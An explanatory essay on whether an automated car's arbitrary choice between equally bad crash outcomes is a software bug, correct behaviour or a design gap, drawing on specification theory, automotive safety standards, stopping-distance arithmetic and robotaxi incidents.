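# Unavoidable-accident choices in automated driving: software bugs or acceptable design gaps?

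## The disputed case and the positions taken on it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, for instance inside one mapped city, with no human watching the road. An accident is unavoidable if, from a stated moment on, nothing the vehicle can physically do prevents a collision. Braking and steering often still affect whom or what the car hits. If one option is plainly less harmful, few people dispute that the car should take it. The dispute is about cases where every option injures someone and none is better than another. The software still outputs a path, and engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an arbitrary pick is a software fault, correct behaviour when no good option exists, or a gap that the makers should manage like any other risk.

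Much of the writing on crash choices starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment introduced by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes a field split between optimists, who think such cases help in designing crash behaviour, and pessimists, who see little or no value in them. The arbitrary choice is a different puzzle because there is no difference between the options to act on, whereas Foot's question is whether a person may act on the difference between five deaths and one.

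### From sensor data to a path

Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic (2018), in *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem*, describe automated driving as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Cameras, laser radar and other sensors deliver raw data. Algorithms find patterns in the data, calculate the position and size of nearby objects, and use these to work out the free space around the car. A program then computes possible manoeuvres and selects the one with the best outcome, and the car carries it out.

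The selection depends on a prediction of how the scene will develop. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, breaks this step down. For each candidate path the planner (the part of the software that picks the path) has to estimate the possible outcomes, how likely each one is, and how far the sensor data justify confidence in those estimates. It then needs a cost function, a formula that scores the candidate paths so that the car drives the one with the lowest score. Goodall gives a primitive version:

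f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X)

X is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x|X) is the probability of x if the car takes that path. Goodall considers it technically hard to determine the outcomes and their probabilities, and morally hard to assign the severities, because someone has to rate death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale.

That someone did so long before the crash. A human driver who swerves has a fraction of a second, while the logic in an automated car is, as Goodall points out, months or years old when it comes into play. This is why people ask of the car a question that they would never ask of the driver, namely whether the swerve was a bug. A bug is a mistake in code or design that makes a system depart from its specification or from its intended behaviour. The specification is the written statement of what the system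 must do, may do and must not do; the intended behaviour is what the makers meant it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. (Industry standards have definitions of their own, and they do not all agree with this one.)

### Two adults in a narrow street

A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a narrow street when two adults step out from opposite sides 15 m ahead. The car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 18 m to stop. Steering slightly left would hit one adult, steering slightly right would hit the other, and going straight would hit both. Suppose the car steers left, and its specification requires it to brake for people in its path and hit as few of them as possible, but has no rule for which of two pedestrians to spare.

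This case is a tie, a choice between outcomes that the applicable standard ranks as equally bad. The car's choice is arbitrary, meaning that no relevant reason favours the option taken over the other. A tie-breaking rule still determines which option the car takes. It may be a random draw, a written rule, or only the order in which the planner listed its candidates. The specification prescribes no behaviour for this case, whether by oversight or on purpose, and such an omission is called a design gap.

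Small changes to the scene turn the tie into something else. Let the planner count the expected number of people injured, and let each estimate for the left and right paths be uncertain by 0.05 either way. With invented figures, the scores might come out like this:

| Path | Exact tie | Near tie | Clear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Slightly right | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
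| Straight on | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.30 |

In the last column, the adult on the right has perhaps begun to jump back, and neither side of the dispute would defend a car that still goes left, which is an error. The middle column shows a near tie, in which the difference between the options is smaller than the error of the estimate. A planner that follows its scores will go right by a margin of 0.02, and the choice will look justified in the log. The next sensor frame could easily reverse the order, so the choice is arbitrary for practical purposes, even if a noisy estimate is arguably better than none. The dispute therefore covers near ties as well as exact ones. It does not cover the clear case in the last column or the bottom row, since going straight on is the worst option in every column.

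The case in the bottom row could arise in practice. A common proposal for unavoidable collisions is to stay in the lane and brake as hard as possible. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, object that braking alone is also a policy and must withstand scrutiny like any other. In the narrow street, a car following that policy would hit both adults when it could have hit only one. If the specification had contained only that policy, the car would have met it while taking the worst available option.

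Exact ties hardly ever occur, according to the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021). Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, notes there that an automated car has only a probability distribution over possible scenes, and that scenes with exactly two outcomes, kill A or kill B, are a tiny and improbable part of it. He expects the best action to be one that aims between the catastrophes and leaves the largest margin to each. In the narrow-street case, whether this works depends heavily on predicting what the two adults will do. If both were likely to jump back, the middle of the road would be the safest path; it is the worst only because the case stipulates that they keep walking. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic add that sensors may measure the space a group of people fills instead of counting them, and that a car will have no information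 on whether a given impact would kill. These uncertainties make exact ties rarer but near ties more common, because coarser estimates put more pairs of options within the margin of error.

Another kind of case, a disagreement over how to rank the options, can be mistaken for a tie. Two options tie only if they still come out level once the ranking is fixed. Robinson and colleagues imagine an oncoming car that swerves into the automated car's lane. The automated car can take the head-on collision, swerve into the opposite lane and risk hitting an uninvolved vehicle, or swerve towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian. People may argue for years about which is worst, but they can give reasons for their rankings, such as who caused the danger, who is protected by a steel body and who bought the car.

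### No bug, bug, or gap

Those who say the car in the narrow street has no bug argue that nobody can name the action the software should have taken instead, and this is hard to rebut. Had the car gone right, it would have hurt the other adult, and the complaint would be the same. The specification required the car to brake and to hit as few people as possible, and it did both. *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), a commentary on the robotics site Robohub, makes the broader point that the design of automated vehicles does not always have a single right choice, and that engineers should not presume to know it.

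A European Commission expert group came close to this position in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group declined to prescribe an outcome for every possible dilemma. It counted a vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma as "by default acceptable" on two conditions. The vehicle must have complied with the group's main ethical and legal principles and its risk-management principles throughout the sequence leading to the crash, and there must have been no reasonable and practicable earlier action that would have prevented the dilemma. Part of the reason was practical, since makers may need such a rule before they are confident enough to put vehicles on the road. The second condition is awkward for a car that was doing 50 km/h in a narrow street, because slowing down earlier might have prevented the dilemma.

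The opposite camp argues that if a system built to avoid harm reaches a state for which it has no answer, it got there through a mistake. Kuipers compares this to driving lessons, where learners are taught to slow down when turning into a narrow street in case an obstacle appears too late to avoid. For Kuipers, driving skill consists in recognising such "upstream decision points". Philip Koopman, a safety engineer on the same panel, agrees that an automated vehicle should be smart enough to stay out of no-win situations. The advice closely fits the case of the two adults, since at 40 km/h the car would have stopped before reaching them.

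Makers have supplied a premise for this argument. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported in 2026 (*Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*) that David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, thinks a driverless car must never end up in a trolley problem because its makers design it specifically to avoid one. Twohig offered this as a reason to stop worrying. Taken literally, however, it implies that a car that reaches a trolley problem has departed from its intended behaviour. If a mistake in code or design brought it there, that mistake is a bug by definition.

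However, the fact that a car reached an unavoidable accident does not prove an earlier mistake. Goodall cites the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama, who defined an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision follows whatever the machine does next. He also cites later work in the same line of research, according to which even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety among unpredictable drivers, pedestrians and animals. His own example is a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by the queue, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The software could have avoided that collision only by not making the trip. Critics therefore have to identify a specific mistake, and in the narrow-street case the two candidates are the car's speed and the lack of a rule for choosing between the adults. These call for different repairs, because a lower speed would have spared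 both people, while a rule would at best have changed which of them the car hit.

The remaining camp treats the case as a design gap and thinks the word "bug" settles little. Its members want to know how often the case will arise, how badly it will hurt people, and how a change would affect both. Their best argument is that relabeling the case changes none of these quantities. Their approach fits the term "functional insufficiency", which automotive standards use for a hazard that comes from an incomplete specification or limited performance when nothing is broken. The European expert group partly shares this position. It found it hard to identify when ordinary risk management becomes a genuine dilemma, so it treated dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. Goodall expects that no set of human-written rules will cover every scenario. He proposes a separate safety metric for cases in which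 two alternatives lead to similar injuries, and braking and evading as a fallback where the rules conflict or don't cover the situation.

A gap can have a default response even if it has no right answer. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, similarly wants makers to identify the high-risk conditions in which ordinary driving rules may fail and to demonstrate to regulators what the vehicle will do in each. His examples are ambulances, police hand signals and construction sites, where one response is usually better than another, so his proposal only partly applies to ties. A test can confirm that the car brakes and avoids hitting both adults, but not that going left was correct. The gap position has a different danger, which is that a maker could use the word "gap" to excuse a speed setting that any driving instructor would have corrected.

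### What depends on the label

If the arbitrary choice is a bug, people expect the maker to fix it, recall the affected cars and take the blame, which may be heavier than a human driver would face. In Fortune (2016), the engineer Chris Gerdes observed that automation shifts the error from the driver to the programmer, and the philosopher Patrick Lin observed that a programmed collision is premeditated. Lin said the law on this was untested.

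Companies have issued recalls even though the terms are still disputed. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, and Waymo had issued a similar recall some months earlier after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets. Engadget calls the Zoox problem a software glitch, but a system that was never able to recognise smoke may have nothing broken in it. A defect, in the legal sense used in vehicle safety law and product liability, triggers a recall or compensation whether or not it is a bug.

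The fact that a car followed its programming also does little to protect its maker. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* recounts how a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, dragging her 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. The company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from the federal road safety regulator. Because Cruise had left the dragging out of its reports, the case does not show what penalties it would have faced for the driving alone.

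FreightWaves also describes a repair that outsiders could check. The Austin school district counted at least 19 times in one school year when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district could count these failures because it knew the cars were supposed to stop. Outsiders have no such standard for checking an update that sends a car right instead of left in an unavoidable accident. They could check whether an update made cars drive more slowly in narrow streets, and to that extent the demand for repair makes sense only when it concerns how the car drives before an accident becomes unavoidable.

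If the case is a gap, the maker's duties are to document and monitor the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. The European expert group wants makers to record and review the outcomes of dilemmas, including dilemmas recognised only afterwards, update the software accordingly and share data with safety agencies. Documentation could be a problem for makers in light of Lin's remark about premeditation, because a maker that writes down its tie-breaking rule also creates dated evidence that it decided beforehand. To monitor the case of the two adults, the maker would need to record the score of each candidate path and the margin of error as well as video of the crash, since otherwise nobody could tell a tie from a clear case that the software got wrong.

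## What standard makes a behaviour a bug

People who disagree about whether the car in the narrow street has a bug are often judging it by different standards. One engineer checks the specification and finds that the car obeyed it. Another compares the car's behaviour with what the team was trying to build. The injured adult, who has never seen the specification or met the team, asks whether any car should behave like that.

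Whether a behaviour is a bug can be judged by three different tests. Under the specification test, it is a bug if it departs from the specification; under the intent test, if it departs from the intended behaviour; and under the expectation test, if it departs from what users, and others whom the system can hurt, may reasonably expect. Common definitions combine these tests. The lecture slides *Software correctness* quote an older Wikipedia entry that says a bug produces "an incorrect or unexpected result" or unintended behaviour. *Contracts and Assertions*, a set of teaching notes from Aalborg University, counts a program as correct if it "satisfies expectations, intentions, or requirements". Neither definition settles how to classify a program that passes one test but fails another.

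### The three tests in the narrow street

The specification test is the easiest to apply. The car passes it by going left and would also have passed by going right. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the specification allows the car to drive at the limit, its speed complied too.

The intent test needs evidence of what the makers intended, such as design notes, minutes, test cases and code comments. Adobe's *Program Correctness* (2025), a set of conference slides, counts even function names as evidence, on the ground that correctness cannot be separated from human communication. If the planner contained a function called "choose at random" that always returned the first path in its list, the name would be evidence of an intention that the code fails to carry out. But if nobody at the maker ever thought about two adults at the same distance, the car's choice between left and right could not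 depart from any intention. However, a maker that designs its cars to stay out of trolley problems, as David Twohig says makers do, has an intention that bears on how fast those cars enter a narrow street.

The expectation test depends on whose expectations count, because the two adults are not the car's users. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment, and people on the street are part of a car's environment. A pedestrian may reasonably expect a car to slow down where someone could step out, and to brake when someone does. Neither adult can reasonably expect to be the one the car spares, because the other could claim the same.

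The table gives the result for the arbitrary choice and for the speed, and adds two invented variants of the case.

| What the car does | Departs from the specification? | Departs from intended behaviour? | Departs from reasonable expectations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers left when right was equally bad | No | No | No |
| Enters the narrow street at 50 km/h | No | Yes, if the makers meant it to stay out of such situations | Yes |
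| Steers left in every tie, because someone typed "left" into the specification after the team had agreed on a random draw | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Mounts an empty pavement and misses both adults, although the specification forbids leaving the road | Yes | Probably not | No |

The car on the pavement has a bug under the specification test, even though it saved two people from injury. The maker would have good reason to investigate, because a planner that violates a written ban once may do so again when the pavement is full of people.

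### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build systems people rely on use more precise terms than "bug". In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Suppose a programmer enters too high a value for the strength of a car's brakes. The wrong value is a fault, and it lies dormant while the car drives on empty roads. When the car has to stop suddenly, the planner computes too short a stopping distance, which is an error. If the car then hits something it should have stopped for, the collision is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the incorrect result or never uses it.

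Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as service that implements the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do. The specification only describes that function, so a system can fail by departing from its specification or by complying with one that described the function badly. They call the flaw in the second case a specification fault, which may be an omission. Because people often recognise such a failure only from its consequences, they call failures potentially "subjective and disputable". Under this definition, compliance with the specification is not a complete defence, which favours those who say the car has a bug.

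It does not make every omission a fault, however. The paper defines an omission as the absence of an action that someone should have performed, so there has to be a reason why the missing action was required. In the narrow street, one possible fault is the lack of a rule to slow down beside places where people can step out. That fault lies dormant on quiet streets, the error is a speed from which the car cannot stop in 15 m, and the failure is the collision. The other possible fault is the lack of a rule for choosing between the adults. In that case it is hard to find the error, because the planner's state contains two equal scores and both are accurate.

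Zeller's (2003) paper on debugging, *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, defines the actual cause of a failure as a difference between the real world and the closest possible world in which the failure does not occur. A programmer can prove that something is the cause only by changing it and seeing the failure disappear. By this standard, too, the speed caused the collision, not the missing tie-breaking rule, because lowering the speed prevents the collision and adding a rule does not.

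Zeller also warns that a cause need not be an error. The two adults stepping into the road caused the collision too, but that was not a software fault. Calling the speed an error requires a standard for the right speed. The debugging method can therefore narrow down the possible causes, but the three tests are needed to judge whether a cause is an error.

*When Abstraction Fails* (Zeller, 2005) describes a small program meant to sort numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11, because one part of the program passes another a list length that is one too high. A programmer could fix this by correcting the length where the first part passes it on, or by changing the second part to expect a length that is one too high. Until someone has decided on a repair, no particular line is "the" defect. Zeller concludes that locating a defect is equivalent to writing a correct program. Someone can write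 a corrected speed setting for the narrow street, but nobody can write a corrected choice between the two adults.

In a tie, people disagree about whether the selection was a failure at all, whereas in the more familiar case everybody agrees that something failed and argues about where the fault was. The loss of a polar lander, discussed in the University of Washington lecture slides *Specification errors?*, is an example of the familiar case. Each software module worked as specified. The module for the last 40 metres depended on a variable having a particular value when it took over, and the bounce of a landing leg had changed that value. The craft was supposed to land and did not, but the slides leave open whether the fault lay in the specification between the modules, in the code or in the testing.

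### Behaviour that nobody specified

A much-repeated remark, usually credited to a 1985 paper by the computer security researchers William Young, Earl Boebert and Richard Kain, is that a program without a specification cannot be incorrect, only surprising. Zeller similarly writes that without a formal specification, "there are no errors, only surprises", but adds that programmers must then decide whether the surprise is desired. The lack of a specification is therefore not enough to rule out a bug in the narrow-street car, because people still have to judge its behaviour.

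People often call a behaviour a bug without a written specification to judge it against. *Specifications Don't Exist*, published by Galois, a company that works on mathematical proofs about software, points out that many programs, such as web browsers, have no formal specification. *Meditation on software correctness*, a post on the programmer's blog Marginalia, says that most bugs don't breach any stated requirement; the code surprises people, and they quickly invent a requirement that rules out what it did.

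Inventing a requirement after the fact usually does no harm, because everyone would have accepted it beforehand. After a crash it is risky, because whoever was hurt, someone can write a requirement that would have protected them. One safeguard is to state the new requirement without mentioning who was hurt, and to ask whether a competent engineer would have agreed to it the day before. "Slow down where parked vans hide the pavement" passes this test, but "Steer right when two adults are equally close" fails because the engineer would have had no more reason to write "right" than "left".

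A complete specification would not end the argument either. Zeller notes that a specification covering every aspect of a program's state would be as complex and error-prone as the program itself. Even a mathematical proof that code meets its specification leaves open whether the specification is right. The developers of seL4, an operating system core with such proofs, caution that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Smith (1985) had made a similar argument at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The newsletter Computer Things reviews the ways proven code can still have bugs and treats a faulty proof checker as by far the rarest.

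Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three bugs in the formally verified part of libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen, and says one of them was a wrong specification for a decompression step. The two firms were in a public dispute at the time, so this is one side's account. If that account is accurate, code that fails the intent test would have passed the specification test.

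### Freedom left on purpose

A specification's writers may also leave gaps deliberately. The C standard, which defines the C programming language, has separate terms for different kinds of gaps. "Unspecified behaviour" means that the standard allows two or more possibilities without requiring the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) to take a particular one. For example, if a function needs two values, the compiler may compute either first. "Undefined behaviour" means that the standard imposes no requirement at all. If a program divides a whole number by zero, a crash, a wrong result or anything else conforms to the standard. "Implementation-defined behaviour" means that the compiler's makers may choose among the possibilities but must document their choice.

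In these terms, the choice between left and right in the narrow street is unspecified, not undefined. The specification permits either path but excludes going straight ahead, so a car that hit both adults would have a bug by any reading. If the maker had excluded unavoidable collisions from the specification, the behaviour would have been undefined, and a car that accelerated into both adults would have complied. C programmers can tolerate undefined behaviour because they can avoid it, for example by checking for a zero before they divide. Carmakers cannot rule out every unavoidable accident in advance, and the people in front of the car have not agreed to any terms. A driving specification can therefore defensibly leave a tie between paths unspecified, but it would be reckless to leave the car's behaviour in the whole emergency undefined.

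Competent engineers disagree about how much behaviour a specification should leave undefined. Emery (1993), in *An Ada Program Does What It Says?*, compares two versions of POSIX, a common interface to operating systems. The version for the Ada language is carefully written to specify every behaviour, whereas the C version leaves many unspecified. Emery writes as an Ada enthusiast, but he still treats the gaps in the C version as deliberate.

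The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave this kind of freedom a mathematical form in 1975 with his "guarded commands". Each command has a condition in front of it, the guard, and the program may execute any command whose guard is true. Applied to the two paths in the narrow street, a planner could look like this:

cost(left) ≤ cost(right) → steer left

cost(right) ≤ cost(left) → steer right

If the left path has the lower score, only the upper guard is true. In a tie, both guards are true and the program may run either command. To prove such a program correct, the programmer has to show that the result meets the specification whichever command runs. One of Dijkstra's examples was a search for the position of a function's largest value. Several positions may share that value, and any of them is a correct answer. A planner looking for the path with the lowest score is solving the same problem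 for a minimum instead of a maximum.

If each "≤" is replaced with "<", neither guard is true in a tie, and in Dijkstra's scheme the program aborts. If a car's planner returned no path at that moment, every side of the dispute would call it a bug. The two versions behave identically whenever the scores differ, so ordinary test drives would be unlikely to reveal the difference. The programmer who wrote "<" forgot the case of equal scores, which the programmer who wrote "≤" had provided for.

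Dijkstra's argument depends on the outcomes permitted by the specification being equally good. In his example they are, because any position of the maximum serves the purpose. In an unavoidable accident, deciding that steering left and steering right are equally bad takes moral judgement as well as measurement, and a proof about the program cannot supply that judgement.

### Malfunction and insufficiency in the automotive standards

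The car industry splits this question between two safety standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including broken sensors, short circuits and programming mistakes. It defines a malfunction relative to the design intent, so it is close to the intent test.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies when nothing has malfunctioned. These can be performance insufficiencies, such as a camera that cannot see into low sun, or insufficiencies of specification, such as an incomplete specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Either kind stays latent until a triggering condition occurs, such as two people stepping out at once. In 2019, *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues) reported that work on the intended functionality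 was still concentrated on systems that assist a human driver. The 2022 edition of the standard extends to fully automated driving and also covers when the remaining risk is acceptable.

The same crash can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If the specification required 30 km/h in narrow streets and a coding mistake let the car do 50, the hazard came from a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. If the specification allowed 50, nothing malfunctioned, and the hazard came from an insufficient specification. ISO 21448 covers this kind of design gap and requires the maker to deal with it as a safety problem.

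The missing rule for choosing between the adults is harder to classify as a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification has to contribute to hazardous behaviour, and a rule that sent the car right would not change the danger. On that reading, the lack of a speed rule is a functional insufficiency, but the lack of a tie-breaking rule may not be. An assessor could object that a planner without a tie-breaking rule might hesitate or switch back and forth between options with equal scores. That would be a hazard, but any stable rule would prevent it, even one that picked whichever option was listed first.

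### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification explicitly states. The wider the gap, the more often the specification test and the intent test will produce different results. They trace the gap to three causes. A city street is too complex and changes too much for anyone to describe completely. The driving system is also complex and has technical limits. And the system takes over decisions that used to rest on human interpretation and ethical judgement, which nobody had to write down while people were making those decisions.

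They write that, with no driver as a backup, the specification has to tell the system what to do in all situations, even when it may not be able to reach a completely safe state. They also hold that a complete specification of the environment for urban driving is impossible. If both claims are true, every maker of such a car will release it with a specification that lacks something it should contain. A gap alone is then poor evidence of carelessness, so a reviewer has to look at where the gap is and whether the makers could have foreseen it. Anyone who has driven in a town knows that people step out between parked cars, but far fewer would have thought of two adults doing so from opposite sides, at the same distance and the same moment.

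Makers can narrow the gap by limiting what the car has to do. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive only in areas for which detailed maps and test data exist. The maker of the narrow-street car could likewise keep it out of streets where it cannot detect the edge of the pavement, though the service would then reach fewer places.

### Learned models with no written rule

With machine learning, engineers train a model on many examples of driving until its output resembles them, instead of writing down what the car should do. Burton and colleagues argue that this replaces the work of writing a specification with the work of demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intent. They illustrate how hard that is with a model that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, although a person would see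 no difference between the two frames.

If such a model steers left in the narrow street, there may be no line of code and no sentence in any document about the choice. If the model were then treated as its own specification, it could never have a bug, and each retraining would change what counted as correct driving. *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a set of course notes, reports a similar case from a conversation with a member of the team that wrote Microsoft's C# compiler. The team member said that, for one part of the language, the compiler was the only specification, so whatever it did was correct. A correct program could therefore become incorrect when a new compiler came out.

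The three tests help to avoid that conclusion, though they carry different weight than they do for hand-written code. The specification test still works for the vehicle as a whole. A maker can require that the car brake for people and never hit two when it could have hit one, and can check this in simulation without knowing how the model arrives at its paths. A short list of such requirements can count as a specification, since Galois describes specifications as maps that need not dictate everything about a system. But the test no longer works inside the model. There is no written standard for the model's millions of numbers, so nobody can identify one of them as the mistake.

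Evidence of intent also has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the examples the engineers chose for training, the behaviour they rewarded and the scenarios the model had to pass before release. If the makers wanted a cautious car but trained it on many examples of drivers speeding through narrow streets, their choice of examples was a design mistake and a bug in the ordinary sense, even though the code worked as written. The makers may have had no intention at all about the choice between the adults, as with hand-written code. The expectation test does not change, because a pedestrian is entitled to expect the same of a car whether its planner was trained or programmed.

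### Could a maker avoid bugs by specifying less?

If a bug were only a departure from the specification, the easiest way to get rid of bugs would be to delete requirements. Zeller's sorting program outputs 0 and 11, which are in the right order, so the program would be correct under a specification that required only an ordered list. Similarly, a car maker could drop the requirement to hit as few people as possible, and the car that drives straight into both adults would comply. Makers could also write the specification afterwards. eWEEK's *Without a Spec, No Code Is Correct* (2002), a column for software professionals, says the people who scare its author most are those who write the specification after the fact to match what their code appears to do.

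This is a good reason not to rely on the specification test alone. The usual reply is that intent and expectation still apply, because a less detailed specification does not change what the team was trying to build or what a pedestrian may count on. Avižienis and colleagues also recognise deliberate faults, which are bad decisions that someone made knowingly and without malice, often to save money or preserve performance. The people responsible often see such a decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. On this account, if a maker says that it left the speed rule out on purpose, the omission is still a fault, of the deliberate kind.

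One weakness of this reply is that a maker could evade the intent test by keeping few notes and discussing awkward cases by telephone. Judgements would then depend heavily on the expectation test, which is the vaguest of the three and the most easily distorted by hindsight. General intentions are harder to deny, though, because a company that offers the public a driverless car can hardly claim it had no view on whether the car should slow down for people.

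Loosening a requirement is also sometimes legitimate. Avižienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault. Their example is an American air traffic control system whose original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes. A reviewer who finds that a maker has removed a rule can ask when the maker did so, what reason it gave at the time, and whether it would have defended every behaviour that the looser text permits. The maker of the narrow-street car could defend going either left or right, so it gains nothing by leaving that choice open in a true tie. It would find the speed of 50 km/h much harder to defend.

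## Whether the accident was unavoidable

The maker of the narrow-street car can defend going either left or right only if the car had no way to miss both adults. That was true from the moment they stepped out, but a second earlier the car could still have missed them both. Anyone judging such a case therefore has to say which moment they are counting from and why they don't start earlier.

### Counting back from the collision

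A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while they act:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers 4.17 m in its 0.3 s reaction time and another 13.78 m braking at 7 m/s², so it needs about 17.9 m to stop. The adults are 15 m away, and the car is still travelling at about 23 km/h when it reaches them. At 40 km/h it would have stopped in about 12 m. The highest speed at which it could stop in time is about 45 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a small reduction in speed shortens it considerably.

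By the same formula, full braking would have prevented the collision if the car had begun to react 0.2 s before the adults stepped out. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have slowed it to 45 km/h in 0.7 s. But the road ahead was empty at that point, so the car would have needed a reason to slow down other than seeing someone, such as parked vans hiding the pavement. If the software ignored such a reason, the bug lies in its choice of speed.

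Whether an accident was avoidable depends on how far back one looks for a different choice. If taking another street or not making the trip counts, every road accident is avoidable. The limit has to come from a judgment about what information the car should have had and how cautiously it should have driven for the sake of people it could not detect, because physics does not supply one.

### Inevitable collision states

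An accident becomes unavoidable when the car enters an inevitable collision state, from which it will crash whatever it does. If even one sequence of steering and braking commands would avoid the crash, the car is not in such a state, however unlikely the planner is to find that sequence.

Under a strict reading of the definition, the narrow-street car was in such a state 0.2 s before anyone was on the road. The adults were about to step out and the car was already too close to stop, but the sensor data showed neither fact. A planner has to predict what others will do, so it can only estimate how likely a state is to make a collision inevitable. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, reports that researchers see no way for road vehicles to avoid these states completely, so they aim to make entering one less likely.

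A car that tried to rule out every possible collision would have to take evasive action many times a day, which Goodall considers both impractical and dangerous. Goodall gives the example of a driver who approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the driver turns the wheel, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision.

### Distances that keep a car from causing a crash

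Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, set a more modest goal in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that others may drive into an automated car whatever it does. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision itself. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

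d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula uses cautious values for the rear car's maximum acceleration before it reacts (a), its minimum guaranteed braking (b) and the front car's maximum braking (B). If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 7 m. It rises to about 18 m if the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s².

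When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must, after its reaction time, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that follows this rule cannot run into the one ahead unless an assumption fails, for example if the front car hits a wall and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

This formula does not cover pedestrians, but the model also requires cars to take care where visibility is limited and to allow for what a hidden road user might reasonably do. The safe speed then depends on what counts as reasonable. The narrow-street car can stop for someone who steps out 15 m ahead if it drives at no more than 45 km/h. The limit falls to about 23 km/h for someone 5 m ahead and about 13 km/h for someone 2 m ahead. A car that guarded against the last case on every street with parked vehicles would be slower than most cyclists. The maker has to decide which of these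 cases to plan for, and a reviewer can ask to see that decision in writing.

### The claim that the car has already failed

Some engineers think a car that faces a choice of victims has usually made its mistake already. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said that the cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother". If one ever did, he said, that would usually mean a mistake "a couple of seconds earlier". He said the car should almost always brake hard, because it is most confident about what lies directly ahead and can control braking more precisely than swerving. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* reported his remarks but suggested that automated cars might still face such a choice.

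David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, made a stronger version of the claim in 2026. According to Caradisiac, he argues that engineers program the car never to react too late, as a human might. The French site adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops self-driving trucks, also disputes the trolley scenario. But a quick reaction is not always enough. At 50 km/h, the narrow-street car would have had to react within 0.09 s to stop in time, which is less than three frames of ordinary video. It needed to be driving more slowly, or to have a reason to start braking before the adults appeared.

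In 2014, Goodall answered an earlier version of the claim, that automated vehicles would never or rarely crash. He argued that even a perfect car would meet unpredictable road users, and that in imperfect cars hardware fails, software has bugs, and the system misperceives the scene or reasons badly about it. For example, it may recognise a pedestrian but misjudge whether she is about to step into the road. To illustrate the dangers that would remain even if every vehicle were automated, he cited 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists in the United States in 2000. The cars in these crashes had human drivers, many of whom could have done better, so the figures show how often such conflicts arise but not how many are unavoidable.

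Chatham and Goodall disagree less than they seem to. Chatham said "usually", which allows for exceptions such as a truck hitting a stationary car from behind. Twohig's stricter "never" works better as a design goal than as a prediction. For a reviewer, the useful part of the engineers' claim is the advice to check the few seconds before the crash for something the car should have done differently. If the reviewer finds nothing, Goodall's explanation is better.

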